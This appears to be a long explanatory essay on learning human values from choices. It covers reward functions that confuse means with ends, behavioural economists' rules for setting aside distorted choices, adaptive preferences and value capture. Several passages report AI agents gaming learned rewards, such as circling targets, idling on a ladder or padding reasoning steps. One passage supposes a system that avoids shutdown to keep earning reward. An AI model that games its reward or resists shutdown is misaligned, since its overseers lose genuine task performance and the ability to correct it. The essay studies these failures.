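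Suppose the machine has her rewards right, except that it scores a week of headlines at M/20, which is 1, instead of −1. By these scores, always moving earns (1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.21 a week and staying on headlines earns 1, so the machine will have her write alarming headlines forever. It still scores an investigation twenty times as highly as a week of headlines, but each investigation sends her back to about 100 weeks of routine work.

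This error amounts to a degree of conflation of about 10%. In fact, anything above about 6% would lead the machine to the same policy, while below that it would plan her weeks perfectly. The tipping point depends on the setting:

| Reward of the investigation (M) | Weekly chance of leaving routine work (ε) | Best possible average reward | Degree of conflation that leads to the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
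| 3 | 1 in 5 | 0.29 | above 61% |
| 20 | 1 in 15 | 1.12 | above 13% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.19 | above 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | above 0.2% |

When M is large and ε is small, the tipping point is roughly 1/M + ε. Marklund and colleagues can therefore prove, as their first theorem, that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the machine ends up with the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof, in the 2025 extended version of the paper, uses generous margins. For a 10% degree of conflation, it assumes M above 900 and ε below 1/30, although the machine fails in the example above with M at only 20.

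A clean separation of values from incentives would leave only errors that do little harm when a machine optimises the result. This example shows that a nearly correct estimate can still contain harmful errors. If the estimate is nine parts what the reporter wants and one part what is useful to her, a machine that optimises it gives her a career of alarming headlines.

Calling the error "slight" is a little misleading, though. It is small compared with the 20 points for an investigation, but it has to raise the score for headlines from −1 to about 0.2 before the machine changes its plan. The machine must therefore rate something she dislikes above routine work. If it scored headlines at −0.1, it would be wrong by 0.9 points and still plan her weeks perfectly. The plan goes wrong only if the error makes it worth staying on the means, and nobody can tell that from the size of the error alone.

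### How the standard method learns the wrong thing

The comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues assumes that a person judges two clips by the reward inside each one. But people also think about what will happen after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give the example of two short paths through a grid that each lose 2 points, only one of which follows the best route to the goal. The formula predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either path, but most people would pick the one that makes progress toward the goal.

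Marklund and colleagues' second theorem shows that the standard method can learn V* from such people instead of their reward r. Suppose someone compares two single steps from state s₀, one to state a and the other to state b. She scores them at r(s₀) + V*(a) and r(s₀) + V*(b). Because r(s₀) cancels out, the chance that she picks a depends only on V*(a) − V*(b). The standard method assumes that this chance depends on r̂(a) − r̂(b), so with unlimited data it can match her choices only by making the two differences equal. If the comparisons link all the states, r̂ equals V* plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 100%.

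In the reporter's case, with M at 20 and ε at 1 in 100, the machine would score headlines 18.6 points above routine work and an investigation 19.8 points above it. It would then keep her on headlines, and by a third theorem it would do so for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and long-run value. Marklund and colleagues say that it also fails severely in that case, but their theorem covers only single steps.

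The score of 18.6 also depends on the bonus. If the site abolished the bonus, headlines would no longer fund investigations and would lose their long-run value. The reporter would stop writing them, but a machine using the old reward function would keep writing them.

### Where the problem could arise

A setting is sensitive to this mistake when its most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it also has a useful state that is easy to revisit but much less pleasant than average. Earning money often fits this pattern, since a machine could keep doing it indefinitely, while the things people want money for, such as a house, come up rarely.

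Marklund and colleagues give one real example, from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, which can happen only once. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded being close to success.

Their other examples are hypothetical. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist trained on such sessions might learn to value each short abstention. A cured patient would leave and provide no more of them, so the system could do best by its learned values if it asked for one-minute abstentions forever. Its provider would notice and fix this, but the system might then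 learn to value some other intermediate step. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and it learns to value steps towards shutting down, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

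Engineers also reward means on purpose, because it speeds up learning. In a boat-racing game, an agent that received points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle the same targets without finishing the lap. In *ScalePRM* (2025), language models rewarded for correct steps broke simple operations into needless sub-steps. A model in *Stop Summation* (2025) learned to produce steps that looked like thinking, and produced fewer that attempted a solution. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. Poor grading contributed to some of these failures, so they match the theorem's case less closely.

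Rewarding a means can still help for a time. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. When they rewarded good intermediate steps throughout training, the model made more and more redundant tool calls and its overall results declined. When they reduced this reward to zero partway through, the final score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for a model rewarded only for the finished work. The longest task gained most, rising from 0.201 to 0.293. But Zhao and colleagues could tell when to withdraw the reward because they had a separate score for the finished work, which a machine still learning what the reporter wants does not have.

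### When the mistake does little harm

The mistake is much less serious if the machine attaches the reward to actions instead of states. Knox and colleagues study the optimal advantage, which measures how much an action loses compared with the best one. The best action scores 0 and any worse action scores below 0. In the reporter's case, moving on from headlines scores 0, and staying on them scores about −1.19 each week. Knox and colleagues prove that a machine that mistakes the optimal advantage for reward still has the same best policies.

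The same choices can be read as crediting either the steps or the states they lead to. When the reporter compares two steps from the same state, and each step's result is certain, the difference in advantage between the steps equals the difference in long-run value between the resulting states. A machine that credits the states has an incentive to stay in the useful ones. Crediting the steps instead removes that incentive, provided the machine also knows that the best step in each state should score 0. Comparisons within a single state don't supply that information.

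A machine that treats estimated advantage as reward may, if its estimates are off, find a loop of actions whose estimated advantages add up to more than 0 and repeat it forever. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing such a machine with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage at each moment. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task should end.

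In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without creating such loops or changing which policies are best. The machine gains points for moving to a more promising state and loses the same number for moving back, so going in circles earns nothing extra.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that the machine finds the best policy for its reward function, though real training may not find it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model that learns to give better answers to a single question. They prove that, at least over a limited period of training, scoring an answer wrongly has almost no effect if the model was initially very unlikely to give it. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it keeps the model from getting stuck on that answer. But they also found that credit for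 partly correct answers, rather like the points for headlines, can hold a model back if it is much more likely to produce those answers than fully correct ones.

### Learning means and ends separately

A machine could also try to learn reward and long-run value as separate functions. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that a person scores a clip by adding the reward inside it to the value she expects to follow. The machine then fits both parts to her choices. This allows for errors in her expectations, because the machine does not have to treat them as facts about the world.

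They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so the two often made different choices. The method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when expectations weighed more heavily in the choices.

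Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because whatever the person expected to follow was then the same for both and cancelled out. An editor could offer the reporter a similar choice between two weeks that end with the same bonus and traffic figures, one spent writing plain headlines and the other alarming ones. Her choice would show which week she preferred for its own sake, as long as she expected nothing else, such as her reputation, to differ afterwards.

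The single-step comparisons in Marklund and colleagues' second theorem are far less useful. The only reward in them cancels out, so the machine can learn nothing about reward from them unless it also assumes something about what she expects to happen next. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the method, which depends on the normative assumption that people choose by adding up present and expected rewards. A reporter who gives in to temptation would violate that assumption.

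Another approach is to ask people why they want something. For engineers who write reward functions by hand, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend listing a task's objectives and asking why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. But saving time is usually a means too, so the engineer has to decide when to stop asking. Shi and Knox also suggest replacing an outcome with one of its causes if the outcome can't be observed during training. That puts a means back into the reward function, and it works only if the machine cannot produce the cause without the outcome. Some interview methods also try to leave out whatever people want only as a means.

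Van Roy suggests that a machine should keep asking people what they want as it works, whenever a mistake about the reward could have serious consequences. When King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant food as well. A machine planning the reporter's weeks could ask before assigning her a second week of alarming headlines, and she would probably say no.

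Her answer might be different after ten years of bonuses. If she still chose the high-traffic week when both weeks paid the same, Marklund and Van Roy's method would record traffic as something she wants for its own sake. That would be accurate by then, even if the bonuses had led her to care about traffic instead of what she used to care about. Some philosophers call this change value capture.

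## The economists' rule for setting aside distorted choices

People's choices vary with things that seem unrelated to what they want. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who could take either a coffee mug or money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just been given the same mug wanted $7.12 to sell it back. Anyone who wants to know how much students value the mug has to choose one of these figures or find a method that doesn't require choosing.

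Behavioural economists faced this problem well before AI researchers did. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed relying on people's choices where they are consistent and leaving the rest undecided. They don't try to work out the goals behind a choice, which Armstrong and Mindermann later proved can't be done from behaviour alone. In their view, choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

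### Options and circumstances

The economists record each choice as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the setting that may affect what a person picks but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the wording of a question, which option is the default, when the person decides, and a random number mentioned beforehand.

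Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option's own features from ancillary conditions by imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car's colour belongs to the option, because the car is red whoever picks it. Whether the person picked it today or yesterday is an ancillary condition, because it describes her act of choosing, which no longer exists if somebody else chooses for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, and the rest of their method works wherever it is drawn.

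By this test, the reporter's bonus is part of the option, because she would still get the money if her editor chose the alarming headline for her. The method therefore compares an alarming headline with a bonus to a plain headline without one. Her colleagues' admiration for her nerve is an ancillary condition, because they would not admire her for a headline her editor chose. Since admiration is as much an incentive as the bonus, the economists' test does not separate values from incentives.

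### What the rule ranks

Bernheim and Rangel call x unambiguously better than y, written x P\* y, if

for every recorded situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available, the person does not choose y.

Suppose a screen by the reporter's desk sometimes shows live traffic figures. She can write a plain headline, an alarming one, or a false one claiming that all forty taps failed. The bonus scheme is the same throughout.

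| Headlines available | Choice with the screen off | Choice with the screen on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, alarming | Plain | Alarming |
| Plain, false | Plain | Plain |
| Alarming, false | Alarming | Alarming |
| Plain, alarming, false | Plain | Alarming |

She never picks the false headline, so both of the others rank above it. The rule does not rank the plain and alarming headlines against each other, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. This means only that her choices conflict, not that the two headlines are equally good for her.

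However erratic a person's choices are, the ranking cannot be circular. Suppose the plain headline ranked above the alarming one, the alarming one above the false one, and the false one above the plain one. If she were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because each would have another ranked above it. But she always chooses something, so at least one headline must have nothing ranked above it.

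Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes ranking something a person chose below something else she could have had. They illustrate the drawback of this caution with a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps the thirty jars overwhelmed him, or perhaps he didn't much want jam. The rule doesn't rank taking the jam against leaving without it.

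### Deleting suspect choices

To get a fuller ranking, an analyst can delete choices made in conditions that seem likely to mislead. If the analyst deletes the column with the screen on, the reporter's choices rank plain above alarming and alarming above false. Deleting the other column instead puts alarming first. As long as some choices between the options remain, deleting choices can add rankings but never remove any. An analyst who deletes enough choices can therefore get almost any ranking, so the result is only credible if there are good reasons for the deletions.

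The least controversial reason to set aside a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when he reads part of the description. If he was reading in a dark room, most people would trust the choice he made after hearing the options. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and nobody takes this as evidence that the visitors wanted to be hit.

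Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a stricter version of the rule that Bernheim published in 2016. Under this version, a choice counts as a mistake only if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to her and she would have chosen differently without that error. If the reporter misread the lab report and thought thirty taps had failed, her alarming headline would probably meet both conditions. The rule is harder to apply if she read the report correctly but gave no thought to readers who would switch from tap water to sugary drinks. She could have found out about them, but her choices don't show whether an informed choice required her to, so somebody has to decide.

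Evidence about the brain can also justify setting a choice aside. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cited findings about a neural system that learns which cues predict rewards. Repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when the user meets cues linked to the drug. Bernheim and Rangel therefore set aside choices that addicts made near such cues and relied on choices made in other conditions, such as advance commitments to stay away.

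But to call this a malfunction, a scientist needs an idea of what the system should do. That is easy for eyesight, because everyone agrees on what seeing well involves. A scan might show that live traffic figures make the reporter expect more satisfaction from an alarming headline, but the scientist couldn't conclude that she expects too much unless somebody had settled how satisfying a large audience ought to be.

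The person may also say later that she made a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel accept this as a reason to set the choice aside if she says she overlooked or misunderstood some information. They are much more doubtful about letting people settle conflicts between their own choices in general. Suppose the reporter decides on Monday to run a plain headline on Friday, but on Friday she wants the alarming one. Some economists would trust her Monday choice because she was calm, while others would trust her Friday choice because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. If she decides on Monday which choice to trust, she is again deciding in advance, so her decision can't show whether decisions made in advance are better. A further choice about that decision would raise the same problem, and so on indefinitely.

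An analyst could instead go with whatever she chooses most often. But if the traffic screen is on for nine hours out of ten, this favours the alarming headline simply because of how the office is set up. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may decide best under rare conditions. She might decide best in a quiet room with the screen off, but the analyst couldn't tell that by counting her choices.

They suggest marking doubtful conditions as provisionally suspect and checking which rankings change when choices made under those conditions are included or excluded. People who disagree about excluding a choice can then at least see which rankings depend on it.

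### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and assume that beneath a person's inconsistent choices there is a consistent set of preferences, which she would act on if she reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call the attempt to reconstruct these preferences "preference purification". They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have explanations for why attention, hunger and wording sway people, but they have not found a separate reasoner that would produce consistent preferences without these influences.

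To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every available fact. If the facts showed that fruit was better all things considered, SuperReasoner would take fruit. But he may find that weighing the pleasure of cake against the health benefits of fruit doesn't settle which is better. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would not reveal which he really prefers.

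The reporter may be in the same position. If she cares about both accuracy and reach but has no fixed way of trading one against the other, the traffic screen may influence her choice without overriding a settled preference. An analyst who called one of her choices an error would then be attributing to her a preference she doesn't have.

Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification needs no hidden reasoner. The paper explains purification through structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them. A purified preference would then be one that fits with the person's other attitudes. But a case that Infante and colleagues retell shows that there may be several ways to make attitudes fit.

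The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. This combination violates his own theory of rational choice. The two problems differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 89% chance of $500,000, which should not affect the comparison. After redescribing the gambles, Savage decided his second preference was the error and reversed it. Reversing the first instead would also have made his preferences consistent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his way was the only correct one.

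They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households choosing between suppliers of identical electricity often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. But this ranking of suppliers comes from their prices, not from anything in the customers' minds, and there is no such outside ranking for mugs, cakes and headlines.

The objection applies less clearly to Bernheim and Rangel's method, which doesn't assume that a complete set of true preferences exists. Infante and colleagues still consider it similar to purification, because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning and relies only on the consistent choices that remain. Thoma agrees with most of the criticism but thinks this method survives it. She argues that people have basic desires about features of their options, such as accuracy, reach or cost, and combine these desires only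 when they have to choose. Consistent choices suggest that the desires are clear enough to favour one option, while choices that still conflict once real misunderstandings are ruled out suggest that the desires are too vague to do so. Leaving the plain and alarming headlines unranked may then accurately describe what the reporter wants.

This gives the rule a better foundation, but Bernheim and Rangel, who treated choices as the standard, had hoped to do without one. Thoma treats choices as evidence of desires, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again, because a machine would have to assume that people combine their desires reasonably well when nothing misleads them.

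### Laundered preferences and the case for leaving choices alone

Philosophers have also proposed correcting preferences for reasons other than inconsistency. Goodin begins *Laundering preferences* (1986) with a problem for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people. If satisfaction is all that counts, feeding a starving man and indulging his sadism can be equally good. Goodin proposes "laundering" preferences, which means filtering some out before adding up the rest.

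In the version reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), he argues that people already do much of this themselves when they take part in public decisions. American voters who re-elected politicians after prosperous years seemed to respond more to the national economy than to their own finances. People also vote for projects that will bring few benefits until long after they have died. On this view, the laundered preferences are ones the voter actually expresses in another role, so nobody has to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her. The reporter might write alarming headlines and then vote for a press code that discourages them.

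Some malevolent preferences would survive, and Goodin wants officials to disregard those. He considers this a mild form of paternalism. Officials would ignore certain demands without forcing anyone to do anything, and most of his arguments for ignoring them appeal to what the person already prefers rather than to a theory of her true interests.

But laundering does not always correct a mistake about what someone wants. A sadist may understand his options perfectly and choose cruelty every time, and a machine that left his sadism out of its estimate would describe him wrongly. It would do better to record the preference and refuse to act on it, but refusing requires a moral judgement that cannot come from studying the sadist. The reporter's two roles raise a similar difficulty. Her vote may show what she cares about when no bonus is involved, or only what she supports when she gives up nothing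 by doing so.

Anti-paternalists would leave people's choices as they are. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2018) accuses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularised steering people towards better choices, of switching between two meanings of the phrase in his title. Sugden proposes the opportunity criterion instead, by which a person is better off whenever she gains options without losing any, whatever she then picks. In a reply to commentators on his book *The Community of Advantage*, he argues that opportunity comes before welfare. He thinks of economists as advising citizens, who have to agree to their institutions, rather than a planner who looks after them. A reporter who knows that the traffic screen sways her might still want her employer, or her software, to publish the headline she picked.

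Thoma takes this argument seriously. She asks why, if respecting people means deferring to them even when they are wrong about what is good for them, we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it. A machine that took ordinary choices at face value would also need no theory of mistakes, and its makers would have one less excuse for overriding people. It would still learn some of what people value beyond their own comfort, since they boycott companies and pay extra for eggs from uncaged hens. But it would also have to accept the effects of advertising, habit and the bonus on those choices. The opportunity criterion can't be used to deal with these effects, because it ranks sets of options and not the options themselves. For example, it ranks a choice of three headlines above a choice of two for the reporter, but a machine that has to write a headline can't use it to decide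 which one to write.

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points to limits of the opportunity criterion. The two sides partly agree. Infante and colleagues do not object to economists tidying up inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as they don't present the result as what the person wanted all along. They compare this to a study of unemployment that has to give everyone a single home address, including people with two homes or none.

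### What a value learner could take from it

Most value learning involves this kind of tidying, usually unannounced. The comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues gives every option a number, so it always produces a complete ranking. If the reporter makes nine out of ten choices between plain and alarming headlines with the screen on, the formula puts alarming ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. That figure doesn't show that her choice depended on the screen. A machine using Bernheim and Rangel's rule would keep her choices with the screen on separate from those with it off, and leave the pair unranked.

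A partial ranking can still be useful. Both of the other headlines rank above the false one whichever column the analyst deletes, so a machine could rule out the false headline without deciding whether live traffic figures mislead people. To choose between those two, it could ask the editor, leave the decision to her, or report that the plain one ranks higher on the assumption that the figures do mislead people. If she rejected that assumption, she would know which conclusion to distrust.

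The rule is fragile with real data. If the reporter clicks the false headline once by mistake, it is no longer unambiguously worse than the one she meant to click. Among millions of clicks, nearly every option will have been chosen over nearly every other at least once. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that inconsistencies across all conceivable situations might make choice almost useless as a guide. A machine could ignore rare exceptions, but it would have to decide how rare they must be, and which were slips and which were moments of clarity. It would also need a model to predict her choices from sets of headlines she has never been offered.

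Edelman and colleagues add that such methods only exclude choices. Deleting a choice made in front of the screen removes suspect evidence, but it does not show what the reporter cares about in the choices that remain. She may prefer the plain headline because she cares about her readers or because she fears a complaint, and a machine that had to write a new kind of story would need to distinguish these reasons.

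The rule also detects a possible problem only when choices conflict, and an incentive that never varies may produce no conflict. Suppose the site doubles the bonus and the reporter now picks the alarming headline over the plain one every time, with the screen on or off. The rule then unambiguously ranks alarming above plain. That ranking is correct for the options she faced, which were an alarming headline with a bonus and a plain one without. But a machine that treated it as her view of good journalism would be mistaken if she was writing against her convictions. Choices between headlines with the same bonus would help here too, but the site's archive contains none.

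Deleting every choice made under the bonus would leave no choices to base a ranking on. Bernheim and Rangel face an extreme version of this problem with young children and people with dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect. They suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. For the reporter, these might be journalists on a fixed salary at another site. The machine would have to know that their values were similar to hers, but her values are what it is trying to learn. These journalists may also have taken salaried jobs because they cared less about a large audience. And if ten years of bonuses have changed what the reporter values, even perfectly matched journalists would show only what she might have valued without the bonuses.

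## Values that were themselves shaped by pressure

Correcting for an incentive makes sense only if the person still values something that the incentive hides. After ten years of bonuses, the reporter may have no such value left and may judge stories by how many people open them. Her choices would then no longer conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would accept them all. Goodin's laundering wouldn't remove her taste for popular stories either, because it isn't malevolent enough. Anyone who calls her view a distortion has to explain why a value she sincerely holds and acts on every day isn't hers.

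### Sour grapes and lifelong habits

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to what they think they can get. Jon Elster described these preferences in 1983 using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. But people also lose interest in things because they learn more about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by how the change happens. Adaptation is unconscious and spares a person the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

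Suppose the reporter applied several times to join the site's investigations team, never got in, and now finds investigations dull. A colleague spent a year on the team and also found the work dull. Both turn down the same assignments and give the same reasons. On Elster's account, only the reporter has an adaptive preference, but a machine couldn't learn this from what they do now. Asking her wouldn't help either, because she doesn't know that being turned down changed what she likes.

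Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum wrote about people whose preferences adjust to their circumstances over a lifetime. Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also "just something women have to put up with". An observer who knew the fox's past could say that he once wanted the grapes, but a woman who has expected violence from husbands since childhood may have no earlier preference to go back to.

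LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that many writers therefore refuse to measure wellbeing by happiness. Nussbaum looks instead at whether people can do certain things that matter in any human life. Somebody has to decide what those things are without relying on the preferences they distrust.

### Bargains that look like preferences

Vasanti never said she liked being beaten, and she may have stayed because she had nowhere better to go. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often mistake reasonable bargains like this for adaptive preferences. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes three ways they make this mistake.

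Value learning methods sometimes mistake a lack of options for a preference. A person's choice shows only how she ranks the options she has. If every journalism job in a reporter's town pays by traffic, her ten years at a local news site may show only that she prefers the job to unemployment.

Outsiders can also overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband, because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she angers him. She does value her health, but she needs the money and the safety sooner.

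Finally, they can mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that these practices limit their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing that veiling brings.

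Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that they might give up if they examined them and lived in better conditions. People need not form these preferences unconsciously or irrationally. The definition explicitly relies on an idea of flourishing, which Khader keeps vague so that outsiders have to work out the details with the people concerned.

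She also accepts that a choice can be rational and still express an adaptive preference. In such cases she would change the conditions and leave the preference alone. The reviewer wonders why anyone should then call the preference adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a woman who marries a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter, and argues that forced trade-offs like hers are not adaptive preferences. The distinction would matter for a machine trying to help her. If it recorded marriage as something she valued for its own sake, it might look for a better husband for her instead of another way to feed her daughter.

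### When a metric takes over

Pressure can also change values in comfortable surroundings. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people with rich, subtle or still-forming values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture happens when they adopt that version unchanged and it comes to dominate their reasoning.

Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as legal research or serving nearby poor communities. Students often chose between them by visiting, talking to people and thinking about what they wanted from a legal career. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings, then quickly lost donations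 and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions and worked to improve what the ranking formula counted, chiefly new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

The rankings affected administrators and students differently. Administrators had to chase a higher rank whatever they believed, so Nguyen attributes their behaviour to perverse incentives. If the rankings disappeared, some administrators might return to the old mission. Some students cared about rank only because employers did, but Espeland and Sauder report that most seemed to care about it directly. Many had probably adopted the ranking as their goal before working out what they wanted from law school, so removing the ranking would not uncover an earlier value.

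Capture doesn't require a reward. The United Nations publishes a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking is a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and focused on raising their rank, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. A machine that corrected only for the influence of pay would miss this kind of pressure.

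People may also keep describing their values in the same words while a metric takes over how they apply them, which Nguyen calls application capture. An academic still says that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges her articles by their citations. The reporter might sincerely say that she wants to inform the public, then use page views to decide whether a story did. A machine would record public service if it asked for her values and traffic if it watched her behavior, and it couldn't simply treat either answer as the value and the other as a distortion.

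A person can use a number without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines someone who wears a Fitbit, which counts steps, because he wants to feel less clumsy and stiff. After a few months he considers whether the walking has helped, and if it hasn't, he tries something else, so the step count remains a means. The reporter's traffic figures are still a means only if she ever asks what they are for and would act on the answer.

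### Whether the person approves of the value

Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy suggests testing a desire by whether the person identifies with it, which seems to respect her own view. People have desires about their desires. The reporter may want a large audience and also wish that she didn't care about it, in which case the desire is not fully hers. If she wholeheartedly identifies with wanting the audience, Frankfurt would count the desire as her own, whatever produced it.

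The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a Deferential Wife, who poses a problem for Frankfurt's test. She wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to have no mixed feelings about this. She therefore passes the test, although the upbringing that taught her to defer may also have taught her to approve of deferring.

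The bonus could have done the same to the reporter, who is now proud of wanting traffic. A machine that relied on her approval would treat the result of the pressure as evidence that the pressure did no harm.

Some philosophers would accept her approval anyway. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays in an abusive relationship can be autonomous if she has reflected critically on her options. Westlund thinks people can freely commit themselves to norms that subordinate them if they are prepared to answer to others for that commitment. Westlund's condition would at least exclude a reporter who refuses to discuss why audience size matters. But a captured reporter may meet it, because numbers are easy to defend. Nguyen regards this as one of the attractions of metrics, which institutions design so that everyone can understand them.

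### How the value developed

John Christman judges whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire by how the desire developed. Under his conditions, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, she is autonomous if she did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

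Somebody could apply this to the reporter by showing her ten years of her headlines next to her pay slips. She might be horrified to see that her standards moved with her bonus. Or she might say she is glad the bonus taught her to stop writing for other journalists. Her reaction would be useful evidence beyond what Frankfurt's test would collect, since she may never have noticed the pattern.

The machine would still have to decide how much the reporter's reaction counts, because she already has the values in question when she looks at the pay slips. If it instead relies on what she would have said ten years ago, it has to predict her answer, which may differ from the one she gives now. Her younger self might have resisted a change that she now regards as growing up.

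The self-reflection condition is meant to deal with this. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that endorsement doesn't count when given under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, and doubts that victims of oppression always meet this requirement. The requirement would probably exclude the Deferential Wife. Its implications are less clear for a newsroom with hourly traffic targets, where people can reflect but rarely have time, because someone has to decide how much time is enough.

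A person can also pass Christman's test and still have lost some control over their values. People often buy a Fitbit because they expect the step count to change their motives, so they have no reason to resist when it does. Nguyen tells of a couple, John and Shelley, who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends on a European holiday because they hadn't taken enough steps. If they had agreed to this in advance, their values would be autonomous by Christman's standard, but Nguyen would still say they had given up control over the details of what they cared about.

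Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, concludes that tests of autonomy do not identify adaptive preferences in a way that matches people's intuitions, and that identifying them requires a theory of the good. The reviewer of Khader's later book objects that although telling women to abandon their culture may be disrespectful, this does not prove that their preferences are autonomous. Even so, the case of the Deferential Wife supports Khader's conclusion. People who think something has gone wrong in her life usually think so because of what she wants, and then look for a fault in how she came to want it.

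### Judging a value by its origin

Discarding every value that began as a response to pressure would be simpler, but it would exclude far too much. Children often learn to tell the truth because adults punish lies and trust honest children with more freedom. Many of them grow up to value honesty even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Rejecting honesty because it began as a way to gain trust would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief or value solely by where it came from.

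The rule also can't keep only values that people invented for themselves, because there may be none. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, people can be autonomous without being the ultimate source of their values, as long as they can assess them critically. Nguyen also doesn't object to values that come from other people. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, and would have been disappointed if his taste still matched hers exactly ten years later.

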